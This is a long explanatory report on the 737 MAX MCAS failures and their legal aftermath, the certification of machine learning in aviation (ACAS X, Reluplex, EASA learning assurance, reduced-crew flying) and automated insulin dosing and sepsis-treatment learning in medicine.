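In March 2016 Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual and out of the list of differences between the MAX and the previous model. It argued that MCAS worked automatically in the background, that pilots would not normally encounter it, and that existing procedures covered any failure. A rule also required manufacturers to leave out of manuals any information that was unrelated to safety or about things the crew could not control. The FAA agreed to Boeing's proposal, although nobody recorded the reasoning in the minutes, and its final report on pilot training in July 2017 did not mention MCAS.

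Boeing relied on the runaway stabiliser procedure, which was for a stabiliser that keeps moving. MCAS moved the stabiliser for a few seconds, stopped when the pilot trimmed, and waited before moving it again. A large wheel in the cockpit spins whenever the stabiliser moves, but the noise of the stick shaker may have masked its sound. Pilots had learned the procedure on earlier 737s, and Boeing did not include it again in MAX training.

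An "AOA DISAGREE" alert should have warned pilots that the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different values. On the MAX, it worked only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air's aircraft did not have. Pilots familiar with the older 737 could reasonably have taken the lack of an alert to mean that the sensors agreed. The missing alert also made the fault harder for mechanics to find.

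Boeing had thus treated pilots as a backup while withholding information they needed to do that job. In certification, too, KNKT notes that safety calculations often relied on the crew to deal with a failure but did not include human error in the calculated risk.

### Certification by the manufacturer's own staff

Under a system called Organization Designation Authorization, which the FAA adopted for Boeing in 2009, the company appoints employees to perform some of the FAA's checks on new airliners, such as determining that a design meets the airworthiness rules. An FAA office supervises these employees through audits and inspections, and takes part in reviewing novel or safety-critical features.

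This arrangement depends on the manufacturer telling the FAA about important changes. When Boeing increased MCAS's authority, it briefed the FAA's flight-test staff and updated a description of the system. But it did not update the stabiliser's safety assessment, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change. KNKT found that Boeing had failed to submit required documents and that the FAA had not adequately supervised the company's delegated staff.

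Delegation does not explain everything. FAA staff helped review the certification plans for MCAS, and they accepted its removal from the manual. KNKT also found that the assumptions about pilots were standard in the industry, so independent engineers might have used them too.

The official inquiries emphasised different causes. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, counts nine contributing factors in the Indonesian report, which also criticised Lion Air's maintenance and crew training. The House report, written by the committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, put most of the blame on Boeing and the FAA. Its main themes included production pressure, concealment by Boeing, and conflicts of interest among staff acting for the FAA, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Boeing replied that it had "learned many hard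 lessons", as reported in Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020).

Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The committee answered that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the rules were defective. KNKT's finding about missing documents casts some doubt on the claim of compliance, but its finding about standard assumptions supports the committee. Following the documentation rules might have alerted more specialists, but it would not by itself have corrected the three-second assumption.

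### The criminal case against Boeing

In 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA about MCAS. The charge did not address whether the design was negligent. Prosecutors immediately suspended the case under a deferred prosecution agreement, which let Boeing avoid a conviction if it paid a settlement and complied with anti-fraud laws.

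Families of the victims said that prosecutors had negotiated the agreement without their knowledge. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, gives his account in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026). In October 2022 Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that the Justice Department had violated the families' right to consultation, but he later concluded that he could not give them a remedy. The court also recognised the dead as victims of the alleged fraud. Cassell reasons that if Boeing had told the FAA the truth, pilots would have received training that prevented the crashes.

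In January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term was due to end, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The Justice Department decided that May that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty. O'Connor rejected the plea deal. In May 2025, under a new administration, prosecutors offered terms that required no guilty plea. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026), a Reuters report, breaks down the $1.1 billion:

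- $444.5 million for the victims' families, divided equally among the 346 dead, or about $1.28 million for each
- a fine of $243.6 million
- $455 million for Boeing's own compliance, safety and quality programmes

The Justice Department argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, which would then escape further punishment. It also said it had sought the families' views for years. Boeing said it deeply regretted the crashes, had paid substantial compensation and had improved its internal processes. Its lawyer told the appeals court that more than 60 families supported the agreement and that dozens more did not oppose it.

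Thirty-one families opposed it, according to Yamat's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court to revive*. One was the family of Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law on the Ethiopian flight. He said there could be no meaningful accountability without a trial.

O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he thought the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". He held that a judge could not block a dismissal merely for disagreeing with prosecutors about the public interest. A federal appeals court unanimously rejected the families' challenge in March 2026 (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026). In May it refused to rehear the case, saying it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing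 Criminal Case*, 2026).

### The civil verdicts

Boeing settled almost all the families' lawsuits out of court, generally on confidential terms. The last one over the Lion Air crash ended in February 2026. Only a few cases from the Ethiopian crash have reached a jury:

| Date of verdict | Award | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $28.45 million | A passenger whose husband sued |
| May 2026 | $49.5 million | Samya Stumo, a 24-year-old American |
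| August 2026 | $29 million | Michael Ryan, an Irish-born United Nations employee |

The August award, reported in CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026), left two lawsuits over the Ethiopian crash unresolved. These verdicts provide little evidence of how a jury would judge the design of MCAS. At the Stumo trial, Boeing's lawyer agreed that the family deserved substantial compensation and said the two sides disagreed only about the amount, according to Știrile ProTV's Romanian news report *Boeing, obligată să plătească 29 de milioane de dolari familiei unei victime*.

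The Polish airline LOT accused Boeing of fraud and initially sought $250 million for income lost while the MAX was grounded. Boeing contested the claim, and a Seattle jury found in its favor in May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *US jury finds Boeing not guilty in 737 MAX grounding lawsuit* (2026). The case was the first lawsuit by an airline over the MAX to reach trial.

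## Artificial intelligence in the cockpit, from 1990s research to the rules of 2026

MCAS was conventional software, but researchers had been testing AI in aircraft since the 1990s. In flight tests, one group used an expert system to monitor the crew, and another used neural networks to adjust the controls.

### Two research systems of the 1990s

In June 1994 researchers from the German armed forces' university in Munich flew the Cockpit Assistant System (CASSY) on a converted VFW 614, a small airliner. CASSY was an expert system with a model of what a crew should do at each stage of an instrument flight, such as when to extend the flaps or begin a descent. It compared the pilots' actions with this model and, when they differed, tried to determine whether the pilots had made a mistake or changed their plan. A turn off the route near a thunderstorm was probably deliberate, so the program calculated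 a new route. If it found no reason for the deviation, it warned the crew in a synthetic voice.

Bainbridge had objected to making people watch machines for rare events. In CASSY, the computer monitored the pilots instead, and they stayed in command. But it could assess an action only if its rules covered the situation, and someone would have had to keep those rules current for every aircraft type and airline. It also needed air traffic control's instructions to the crew, which it had to get by speech recognition from the pilots' replies. These demands and the lack of an agreed way to certify CASSY probably explain why no manufacturer put it into an airliner.

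From 1999 NASA flew neural networks with direct influence over the controls of a modified F-15 fighter, aiming to keep a damaged aircraft flyable. The first networks had learned the aircraft's aerodynamics on the ground. A later version kept learning in flight. The computer predicted how the aircraft should respond to the stick, measured how it did respond, and adjusted the network to reduce the difference. NASA then held one horizontal tail surface still to imitate a jammed control. With the network on, the pitch response generally improved, but pilots tended to overcorrect in roll, so each correction led to another.

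That was a weak case for fitting the system to airliners, which rarely suffer such damage. Certification was a bigger obstacle, because a regulator approves a particular program, and a controller that keeps learning will soon differ from the one approved. It might also learn the wrong thing, as Stengel had warned in 1992.

### Collision avoidance calculated in advance

TCAS, the collision warning system involved at Überlingen, follows rules that engineers wrote and tuned by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory described encounters between aircraft mathematically and had a computer find the best advisory for each.

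They used a Markov decision process, which has a set of possible states and actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a score for each step. The next state depends only on the current state and action. For vertical advisories, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes a state with five parts: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time to closest approach and the previous advisory.

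The computer starts at the closest approach and works backwards, giving every action in every state a value:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

R is the immediate score for taking action a in state s, and P is the probability that state s′ comes next. The maximum is the value of the best action in s′, and the sum covers all possible next states. Engineers calculate these values once, on the ground, and store them in a table. In flight, the system looks up its current state about once a second and issues the advisory with the highest value.

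The computer fills the table by finding the best policy for a model and a set of penalties that engineers chose, so those choices limit how good the advice can be. The process uses no machine learning.

### One encounter

Suppose that two aircraft are flying level, one 200 feet above the other, and are 20 seconds from their closest approach. The system in the lower aircraft can give no instruction, or it can instruct the pilot to climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute. Allowing five seconds for the pilot to react and a few more for the aircraft to respond, either manoeuvre changes the lower aircraft's altitude by about 340 feet by the closest approach. In this simplified example, the upper aircraft will probably stay level but may climb or descend by 200 feet.

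| Other aircraft | Probability | Separation if silent | If told to descend | If told to climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays level | 90% | 200 feet | 540 feet | 140 feet |
| Descends | 5% | 0 | 340 feet | 340 feet |
| Climbs | 5% | 400 feet | 740 feet | 60 feet |

Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a near-collision, defined as a separation of less than 100 feet, and 10 points for any advisory. Staying silent has an expected score of −50, because it carries a 5% chance of a near-collision. Telling the pilot to climb carries the same risk plus the advisory penalty, so it scores −60. Telling the pilot to descend incurs only the advisory penalty and scores −10, so the system advises a descent.

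Suppose that, 20 seconds earlier in the encounter, there is a 40% chance that the other aircraft will move safely away before the 20-second point and a 60% chance that the system will have to advise a descent then. Waiting is worth 0.6 × −10, or −6, which is better than −10 for an immediate advisory, so the system stays silent for now. In this way, ACAS X can avoid some of TCAS's unnecessary alerts without an engineer writing a rule for each case.

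### Reluplex and the compressed tables

The drone version, ACAS Xu, also advises turns, which adds variables and makes the table much larger. The raw results take up hundreds of gigabytes, according to Christensen and colleagues. After engineers thinned out the horizontal table by a factor of about 180, it still exceeded 2 gigabytes, but a current flight management computer may have only 512 megabytes of memory.

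Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table's values, which reduced the storage needed to about 3 megabytes. Because the networks only approximate the table, one might advise a turn towards the other aircraft in a situation that nobody had tested.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a method for proving statements about such networks. Each node in the networks adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum or zero, whichever is larger. If engineers knew which nodes output zero, the rest would be linear equations, which computers solve easily. But each network has 300 of these nodes, which gives 2<sup>300</sup> combinations. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It searches for an input that would violate the statement, at first ignoring the nodes' output rule. It then repairs the nodes that break the rule, and considers a node's two cases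 separately only if the repairs fail. If the search rules out every case, the statement is true for every input in the range, which testing could not establish.

Reluplex checked ten properties, including that a network should advise a sharp right turn if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. It proved most of the properties for the networks it examined, found counterexamples to others, and ran out of time on one.

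Even a complete set of proofs would have covered only ten properties, which do not describe everything a collision avoidance system should do. The proofs did not show that the networks matched the table everywhere. They also concerned single advisories, whereas a collision depends on a sequence of advisories and on how both aircraft move. Later researchers proved some properties of whole encounters for simplified systems. The method becomes exponentially slower as networks grow, and Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison in which no tool was both complete and able to handle large networks.

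### A second table for the network's mistakes

Christensen and colleagues use a "safety net" so that they don't have to trust the network. They run the trained network on every state in the original table and record each state for which it gives the wrong advisory. In flight, the program first checks whether the current state is on this list. If it is, the program uses the stored advisory. Otherwise, it uses the network's.

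They tested the idea on simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X. For turns, the networks gave the right advisory in 99.65% of about 2.15 million states, leaving roughly 7,500 exceptions. For climbs and descents, they were right in 97.77% of about 36 million states, leaving some 800,000 exceptions. The system for turns took up about 5 megabytes, and the one for climbs and descents about 223. A workstation produced each answer in well under a thousandth of a second.

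Safety does not depend on how well the network has learned, because a worse network would only make the list of exceptions longer. But the guarantee covers only the states in the table. For states in between, the program uses the nearest one in the table, whereas the original tables interpolate. The simplified horizontal system also fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet a second. One section of the full drone system would have about 20,000 times as many states, so nobody yet knows how large its safety net would be.

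ACAS X itself is further along. In April 2026, AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing* reported that Reliable Robotics had tested an ACAS X-based system for remotely piloted aircraft on FAA-contracted flights near a California airport.

### Vision-based landing and Garmin Autoland

A safety net needs a table of correct answers, and no such table exists for the images that a camera might record.

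Airliners have landed automatically since the 1960s by following radio beams from equipment beside the runway. Airbus wanted to do without that equipment, and in December 2019 an A350 took off automatically at Toulouse using image recognition to follow the runway. By mid-2020 the project had made more than 500 flights, but about 450 of them only collected video. Six flights, each with five take-offs and landings, tested the automatic functions. A machine-learning system recognised the runway in the images, and conventional software calculated how to move the controls. Pilots were on board throughout. Thirty successful landings in a row would show that the idea works, but would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

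Garmin Autoland can land an aircraft without the pilot's help. The FAA first approved it in 2020, on a single-engine turboprop. A passenger can activate it by pressing a button if the pilot collapses, or it can activate itself. It chooses an airport by comparing runways, weather, terrain and fuel, reports its actions to air traffic control, lands the aircraft and brings it to a stop. It finds the runway by satellite navigation. As far as Garmin has disclosed, none of these functions uses machine learning.

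Autoland made its first emergency landing on 20 December 2025, after a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure following departure from Aspen, Colorado. The system took over and landed the plane at an airport near Denver. Its automatic radio calls reported that the pilot was incapacitated, but the operator said that both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks. They had chosen to leave the system in control. The landing showed that Autoland could work outside a test, but not that the people on board would have died without it.

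### The traffic detector that was due in 2026

PilotEye, the learned system closest to certification, is much more modest. Developed by the American avionics maker Avidyne and the Swiss company Daedalean, it uses cameras and a neural network to spot other aircraft, birds and drones, including those without a transponder. Aerospace Testing International reports that it can detect a Cessna 172 at 2 miles. If two light aircraft approach head-on at 120 knots each, that gives the pilot about 26 seconds before they meet. PilotEye only points out traffic, so the pilot still has to keep looking when there is no alert.

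Its certification date has slipped repeatedly. Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reviewed the application in parallel, according to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, reported that the company expected approval by early 2025. In June 2025, when two of four regulatory audits were complete, AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) gave the end of that year as the expected date. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager later said that an AI traffic detector could "potentially" be certified early in 2026.

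No approval appears to have followed by early October 2026, so it seems no regulator has yet certified a machine-learned component for a safety-related job aboard a civil aircraft.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

DO-178C requires developers to trace software to written requirements. They cannot do this for a neural network, because no single number inside it corresponds to a requirement such as "detect a glider against cloud". EASA addresses this with learning assurance, which draws evidence from the data, the training and the finished model's behaviour. EASA first developed the idea in a joint report with Daedalean, a company that hoped to sell the learned systems regulators would be judging.

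Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. Learning assurance adds a second V for the training, which makes a W:

1. Developers state what the component must do and define its operational design domain, the range of conditions it must handle. For a traffic detector, these would include light, weather and distance.
2. They collect and label data, and check that it represents those conditions.
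3. They train the model, stop it from learning any further, and measure how well it handles data it has not seen.
4. They write an exact description of the finished model.
5. They build the model into the aircraft's computer and show that it still behaves as it did in training.

Moving a trained model onto an aircraft's computer can change its results. Computers round numbers, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, and aircraft hardware may use less precise numbers than the training computer. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) treats this as an error budget. If a model must estimate a distance to within 10 metres and its largest error in training was 7 metres, the version on the aircraft is allowed to differ from the original by up to 3 metres.

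Step 3 is weaker in principle because a model can do well on its test data and still fail on new images. EASA asks for a numerical limit on this risk, but Christensen and colleagues note that, according to EASA's own guidance, the theoretical limits for large networks are usually too loose to be useful.

Regulators may also start setting failure rates for learned software, which they have never done for conventional software. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how this could work for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "no entry" sign. Losing the warning counts as a minor failure, which may happen at most once in 1,000 flight hours. The safety analysis divides this limit among the possible causes and allows for two signs on an average flight, which gives the learned component a limit of 2 × 10<sup>-4</sup>. The component has 12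 images to confirm a sign.

Suppose the warning requires a detection in at least six of the 12 images. If the network missed 12% of images, each independently of the others, it would fail to confirm about 1.6 signs in 10,000, so even a fairly mediocre detector would be within the limit. But the images show the same sign from the same camera moments apart, and glare that hides the sign in one will probably hide it in the next. As with Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, multiplying the probabilities as if the failures were independent could make the system look far safer than it is.

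Two standards bodies, Europe's EUROCAE and the American SAE International, are writing the detailed process as a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983. They opened a draft for comment in August 2025 and aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), issued that month, still lists ED-324 as under development. The first edition covers only models that were trained on labelled examples and no longer learn in use, according to slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), so it would not cover NASA's adaptive F-15 controller.

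The draft also covers software only up to design assurance level C, where a failure would have major effects at worst. That software's safety therefore depends on developers classifying the effects of failure correctly. Boeing classified a false activation of MCAS as major.

For more critical functions, developers will probably have to put a conventional safeguard around the learned part, such as a safety net or a monitor that rejects images unlike those used in training. Britain's Military Aviation Authority takes a similar view in *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025), which says the regulator cannot yet prescribe how to resolve, without protection in the system's architecture, the differences between assuring AI and assuring ordinary software.

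### The rules in Europe and the United States

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) divides AI systems by how they share work with people:

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information with no link to a decision | Does not deal with it directly |
| 1 | Helps with information, analysis or decisions | Decides and acts |
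| 2 | Makes some decisions or acts automatically | Cooperates with it and oversees it |
| 3 | Operates automatically | Intervenes little or not at all in real time |

PilotEye is a Level 1 system. Hughes reported in Aerospace Testing International that Daedalean did not expect to have a Level 3 system ready for certification before 2028. The levels apply only to AI, so an A320's envelope protection, which is conventional software, has no level even though it has more authority than PilotEye.

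EASA published its first proposed AI rules on 10 November 2025. They set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2, partly to apply the European Union's AI Act to aviation. They do not yet include requirements for particular kinds of aircraft or operators. A second proposal is meant to add those, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) said it would follow in 2026. Public comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to AVweb.

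On 3 June 2026 the agency also released a draft of its latest concept paper, which gives non-binding guidance. EASA (2026) says the draft extends its framework to Level 3, where the person may be remote or absent. The draft also adds reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which includes rules like CASSY's. The comment period closed on 12 August.

The FAA has moved more slowly towards rules specific to AI. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), it favours working within existing certification requirements and starting with low-risk uses. It distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn in service, and expects the second kind to need different methods. According to a research report published in the US, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical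 Airborne Systems* (2026), it is still uncertain how to certify flight control or collision avoidance that uses machine learning. In June 2026, the FAA and EASA agreed to coordinate approvals of new technology and speed up the introduction of automated flight deck systems (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).

The difference has a limited effect on manufacturers, because most want to sell in both markets and must satisfy both agencies. Neither agency has approved a machine-learning system that could take over a pilot's duties.

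### Flying with fewer pilots

Airlines carry at least two pilots, and three or four on very long flights so they can take turns resting. Dassault, which makes business jets, and Airbus, working with the airline Cathay Pacific, have proposed leaving one pilot alone at the controls during cruise while the other rests. EASA calls this extended minimum-crew operations. Single-pilot operations would have only one pilot on board for the whole flight.

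Manufacturers point out that cruise is usually the quietest part of a flight and that crews already rest in shifts. They argue that better automation could warn the remaining pilot, monitor that pilot's alertness and keep the aircraft safe until the other pilot returned. Proper rest might also leave both pilots fresher for the landing. Airlines would save money by carrying fewer pilots on long routes.

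A pilot shortage is another common argument, but writers sometimes overstate it. Christensen and colleagues cite a projected shortage of about 700,000 pilots by 2043. That figure comes from a Boeing forecast of how many new pilots airlines will need to hire, including replacements for retirees, not how many jobs will stay empty.

Pilot unions, including the European Cockpit Association and the American Air Line Pilots Association, oppose both schemes. They argue that a second pilot catches mistakes, shares the work in an emergency and can take over if the first falls ill. They also accuse manufacturers and airlines of putting cost before safety. Accidents give their argument some support, though unions also have jobs to protect. On the Lion Air flight that landed safely the night before the crash, a third pilot warned that the aircraft was diving. Air France 447 is more ambiguous evidence.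 The captain returned from his rest too late to help, which shows that a resting pilot may be able to do little, but two pilots were already at the controls.

EASA commissioned a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to study whether one pilot could safely fly the cruise phase while the other rested. The group concluded in 2025 that, with existing cockpits, one pilot could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as two. A lone pilot might become incapacitated or drowsy without anyone noticing, would have nobody to check their actions, and would sometimes need to use the toilet. The resting pilot might also be groggy after waking suddenly. EASA put its planned rules on hold and turned to "smart cockpit" technology that could first make two-pilot flights safer.

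A system like Garmin Autoland could deal with some of this, since it can land an aircraft whose pilot has collapsed, but it does not replace a colleague who notices that a healthy pilot has entered the wrong descent rate. CASSY was a 1994 attempt to catch such mistakes, and a modern version might use machine learning to recognise a wider range of them. But if an airliner relied on it in place of a second pilot, its failure could be catastrophic, and the draft ED-324 only covers systems up to two assurance levels below the one required for that risk.

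## Machine learning and automatic control in treatment, 2016–2026

Medicine moved faster than aviation in approving machine-learning components. In 2018 the FDA authorised one to diagnose an eye disease without a doctor. Software also now decides much of the insulin that hundreds of thousands of patients receive, though most of it doesn't use machine learning. Researchers have tried to use machine learning to derive treatment decisions from hospital records, but they have struggled to show that the resulting decisions are good.

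### How a pump decides a dose

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body's cells take up glucose from the blood, so they have to take it as a medicine. Too little insulin for several hours can cause ketoacidosis, in which acids build up in the blood, while too much can leave someone confused or unconscious. An insulin pump delivers a small "basal" flow all day and larger "bolus" doses for meals and high glucose readings.

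An automated system adds a sensor under the skin, which measures glucose in the fluid between cells, and a program that adjusts the pump, typically every five minutes. Insulin given under the skin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect and keeps working for several hours. A program that reacted only to the latest reading would keep adding insulin while earlier doses were still taking effect, so designers make the program forecast glucose levels.

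Control-IQ, made by the American company Tandem Diabetes Care, forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead. According to the FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Control-IQ Technology*, it uses past sensor readings, the insulin already delivered and whatever the patient has entered. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Impact of Treatment Values on Control-IQ Technology* (2023) gives the thresholds, in milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dL):

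| Forecast | What the pump does |
|---|---|
| Above 180 | Can add a correction bolus, at most once an hour |
| Above 160 | Raises the basal flow |
| 112.5 to 160 | Keeps the patient's programmed flow |
| Below 112.5 | Reduces the basal flow |
| Below 70 | Stops the basal flow |

The patient enters body weight and usual daily insulin at the start, and can switch on modes for sleep and exercise. The patient must still attend to every meal, because the sensor registers food only after digestion has begun, by which time insulin is already late. Cambridge University Hospitals' *Tandem tslim X2 Control IQ supplement* tells patients to give a bolus for the carbohydrate they eat, and the pump calculates the dose from a preset ratio.

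Suppose one unit of insulin covers 10 grams of carbohydrate for a patient, or lowers her glucose by 40 mg/dL. Her glucose is 120 mg/dL before a lunch that contains 60 grams of carbohydrate. She needs 6 units, but she guesses 40 grams, so the pump gives 4.

1. The missing 2 units would eventually leave her glucose 80 too high, at 200.
2. As the forecast passes 160, the program raises the basal flow.
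3. The forecast reaches 190. A full correction to 110, the program's aim for these doses, would take (190 − 110) / 40 = 2 units. The program gives about 60% of a full correction, according to diaTribe, a diabetes news site, so she gets 1.2 units.
4. The 1.2 units lower her glucose by 48, to about 152, and the extra basal insulin lowers it a little more.

This simplified sum ignores insulin still active from the meal bolus, which the real program counts.

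The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If she guesses 80 grams, she gets 2 units too many and her glucose falls towards 40, low enough to make her lose consciousness. The program can stop the basal flow, but if that flow is 1 unit an hour, withholding the excess takes two hours. No pump can remove insulin, so she may have to eat sugar.

### Five systems on sale

The systems available in July 2026 differ in how much they leave to the patient and in what happens when the sensor stops sending readings, according to a comparison by ADCES (2026), an American association of diabetes educators.

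| System | Automatic correction boluses | What the patient enters at a meal | If sensor readings stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | Up to every 5 minutes | Grams of carbohydrate | Fixed flow set by the program, then manual settings |
| Omnipod 5 | None | Grams of carbohydrate | Fixed flow set by the program |
| t:slim X2 and Mobi (Control-IQ) | Up to once an hour | Grams of carbohydrate | Patient's programmed flow |
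| twiist | None | Grams of carbohydrate | Patient's programmed flow |
| iLet | Up to every 5 minutes | "Usual", "more" or "less" | Doses based on fingerstick readings for up to 72 hours, then no insulin |

The iLet, from Beta Bionics, automates the most. It needs only the user's body weight to start, then calculates every dose, and the user cannot give or change a dose. This removes arithmetic mistakes, but a user who knows a dose is wrong can do little except pause the pump. The last entry in the table also shows that a safe state for such a device is hard to find. Stopping it protects the user from a wrong dose, but a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin becomes seriously ill, so ADCES advises iLet users to keep a backup supply and a plan for using it.

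Whether these products use machine learning depends on how the term is defined. The MiniMed 780G and the Omnipod 5 recalculate their basal rate from the patient's recent insulin use, and the iLet keeps adjusting its meal doses to the patient's glucose patterns. All three therefore fit some parameters to one patient's data, within limits that engineers set. None of them appears to use a neural network, or rules learned from other patients' records, to choose doses.

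A neural network could probably control insulin delivery. In 2024 researchers at the University of Virginia reported a trial in which 15 adults used a conventional controller and a neural network trained to imitate it, in random order. Their glucose was in the target range 87% of the time with the conventional controller and 86% with the network, which needed about a sixth of the computing. The network's advantage was that it used fewer computing resources, as with the compressed tables of ACAS Xu, the drone collision avoidance system.

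### What the insulin trials showed

Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019), in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, assigned 112 patients to Control-IQ and 56 to a pump and sensor without automation. The share of time that patients' glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the other group. The adjusted difference was 2.6 hours a day. It was largest at five in the morning, when patients were asleep and meals were not affecting the glucose forecast.

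Neither group had a severe episode of low glucose. But 112 patients followed for six months give only 56 patient-years of data, so the true rate could be as high as about 5 severe episodes per 100 patient-years, at 95% confidence. The FDA acknowledged that the trial was too small to measure such events and that its participants were unusually well educated. It ordered a study of at least 1,354 users, each followed for a year.

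The trial also revealed software faults. In March 2019 the investigators suspended automatic control for 33 patients, for up to four weeks, after finding an error that could stop insulin for hours or give an unneeded bolus when delivery restarted. The FDA memorandum lists two malfunctions, one of which wrongly interrupted insulin for about 45 people and caused ketosis, a milder build-up of acids, in one of them. Nobody suffered serious harm, and the company corrected both faults during the trial.

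Later evidence mostly agrees with the trial. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* combined seven randomised trials and found a gain of nearly 12 percentage points in time in range, but no significant reduction in low glucose during the day. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* reports a gain of more than 10 points among over 9,000 users. Its data come from Tandem's database and cover only people with a year of sensor data, so they exclude anyone who stopped using the system within the year.

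*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) tested the iLet against a tougher comparison group, because about 30% of the people receiving standard care already had an automated system. Over 13 weeks, glycated haemoglobin, a blood measure of average glucose over two to three months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% among the 219 iLet users and stayed at 7.7% among the 107 people receiving standard care.

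Severe low glucose occurred 17.7 times per 100 patient-years with the iLet and 10.8 times without it. There were only ten episodes with the iLet and three without, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial could not rule out a real increase. Two children needed extra long-acting insulin because the iLet was already giving the most its program allowed. That maximum also limits how much insulin the device can give if its program adapts wrongly during use.

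### Recalls

The main recalls of automated systems have involved the equipment around the dosing program:

- **Medtronic, 2019–2020.** A damaged ring on MiniMed 600 series pumps, including the 670G, the first automated model, could fail to hold the insulin cartridge in place. The FDA listed 2,175 injuries and one death among the complaints.
- **Insulet, 2023.** The Omnipod 5 app for Android phones dropped a decimal point if the user typed it first, so a request for .5 units became 5.
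- **Tandem, 2024.** An iPhone app crashed and restarted repeatedly, and the constant radio contact drained the pump's battery until it shut down. The FDA counted 224 injuries.
- **Abbott, 2025.** Some FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors gave falsely low readings. Abbott reported seven deaths and more than 700 serious injuries worldwide that might be connected with them.

Investigators did not establish the cause of each reported injury. But an accurate forecast cannot help if the pump has no power, and a program that receives a falsely low glucose reading will withhold insulin, as designed. False angle-of-attack readings similarly led flight-control software on Qantas Flight 72 and the 737 MAX to respond to conditions that did not exist.

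### Learning to treat sepsis from old records

Insulin programs control a single measurement, using a response that is fairly well understood. Sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, has no such single measurement or well-understood response. Doctors give fluids into a vein to raise blood pressure, and if that fails they add vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* puts hospital mortality from septic shock at over 40% and notes that experts still disagree about the balance between the two treatments.

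In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues, mostly at Imperial College London, published the AI Clinician, a program that learned a dosing policy from past patients. It used reinforcement learning to find the doses that led to the highest total reward. The data came from 17,083 patients treated in Boston between 2001 and 2012, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. The researchers turned them into the kind of Markov decision process that underlies the collision avoidance system ACAS X:

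- **States.** They divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 groups with similar vital signs and test results.
- **Actions.** Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor gave 25 possible treatments.
- **Reward.** A patient who was alive after 90 days earned 100 points, and one who had died lost 100.

The program counted how often each treatment had moved patients from one state to another, and used these frequencies to calculate which treatment in each state led to the best outcome. ACAS X's designers could calculate such probabilities from the way aircraft move, but this program's probabilities came only from what doctors had happened to do. The 750 states and 25 treatments made 18,750 combinations. Even if every patient contributed 15 blocks, the average combination would have fewer than 14 examples, and many had none.

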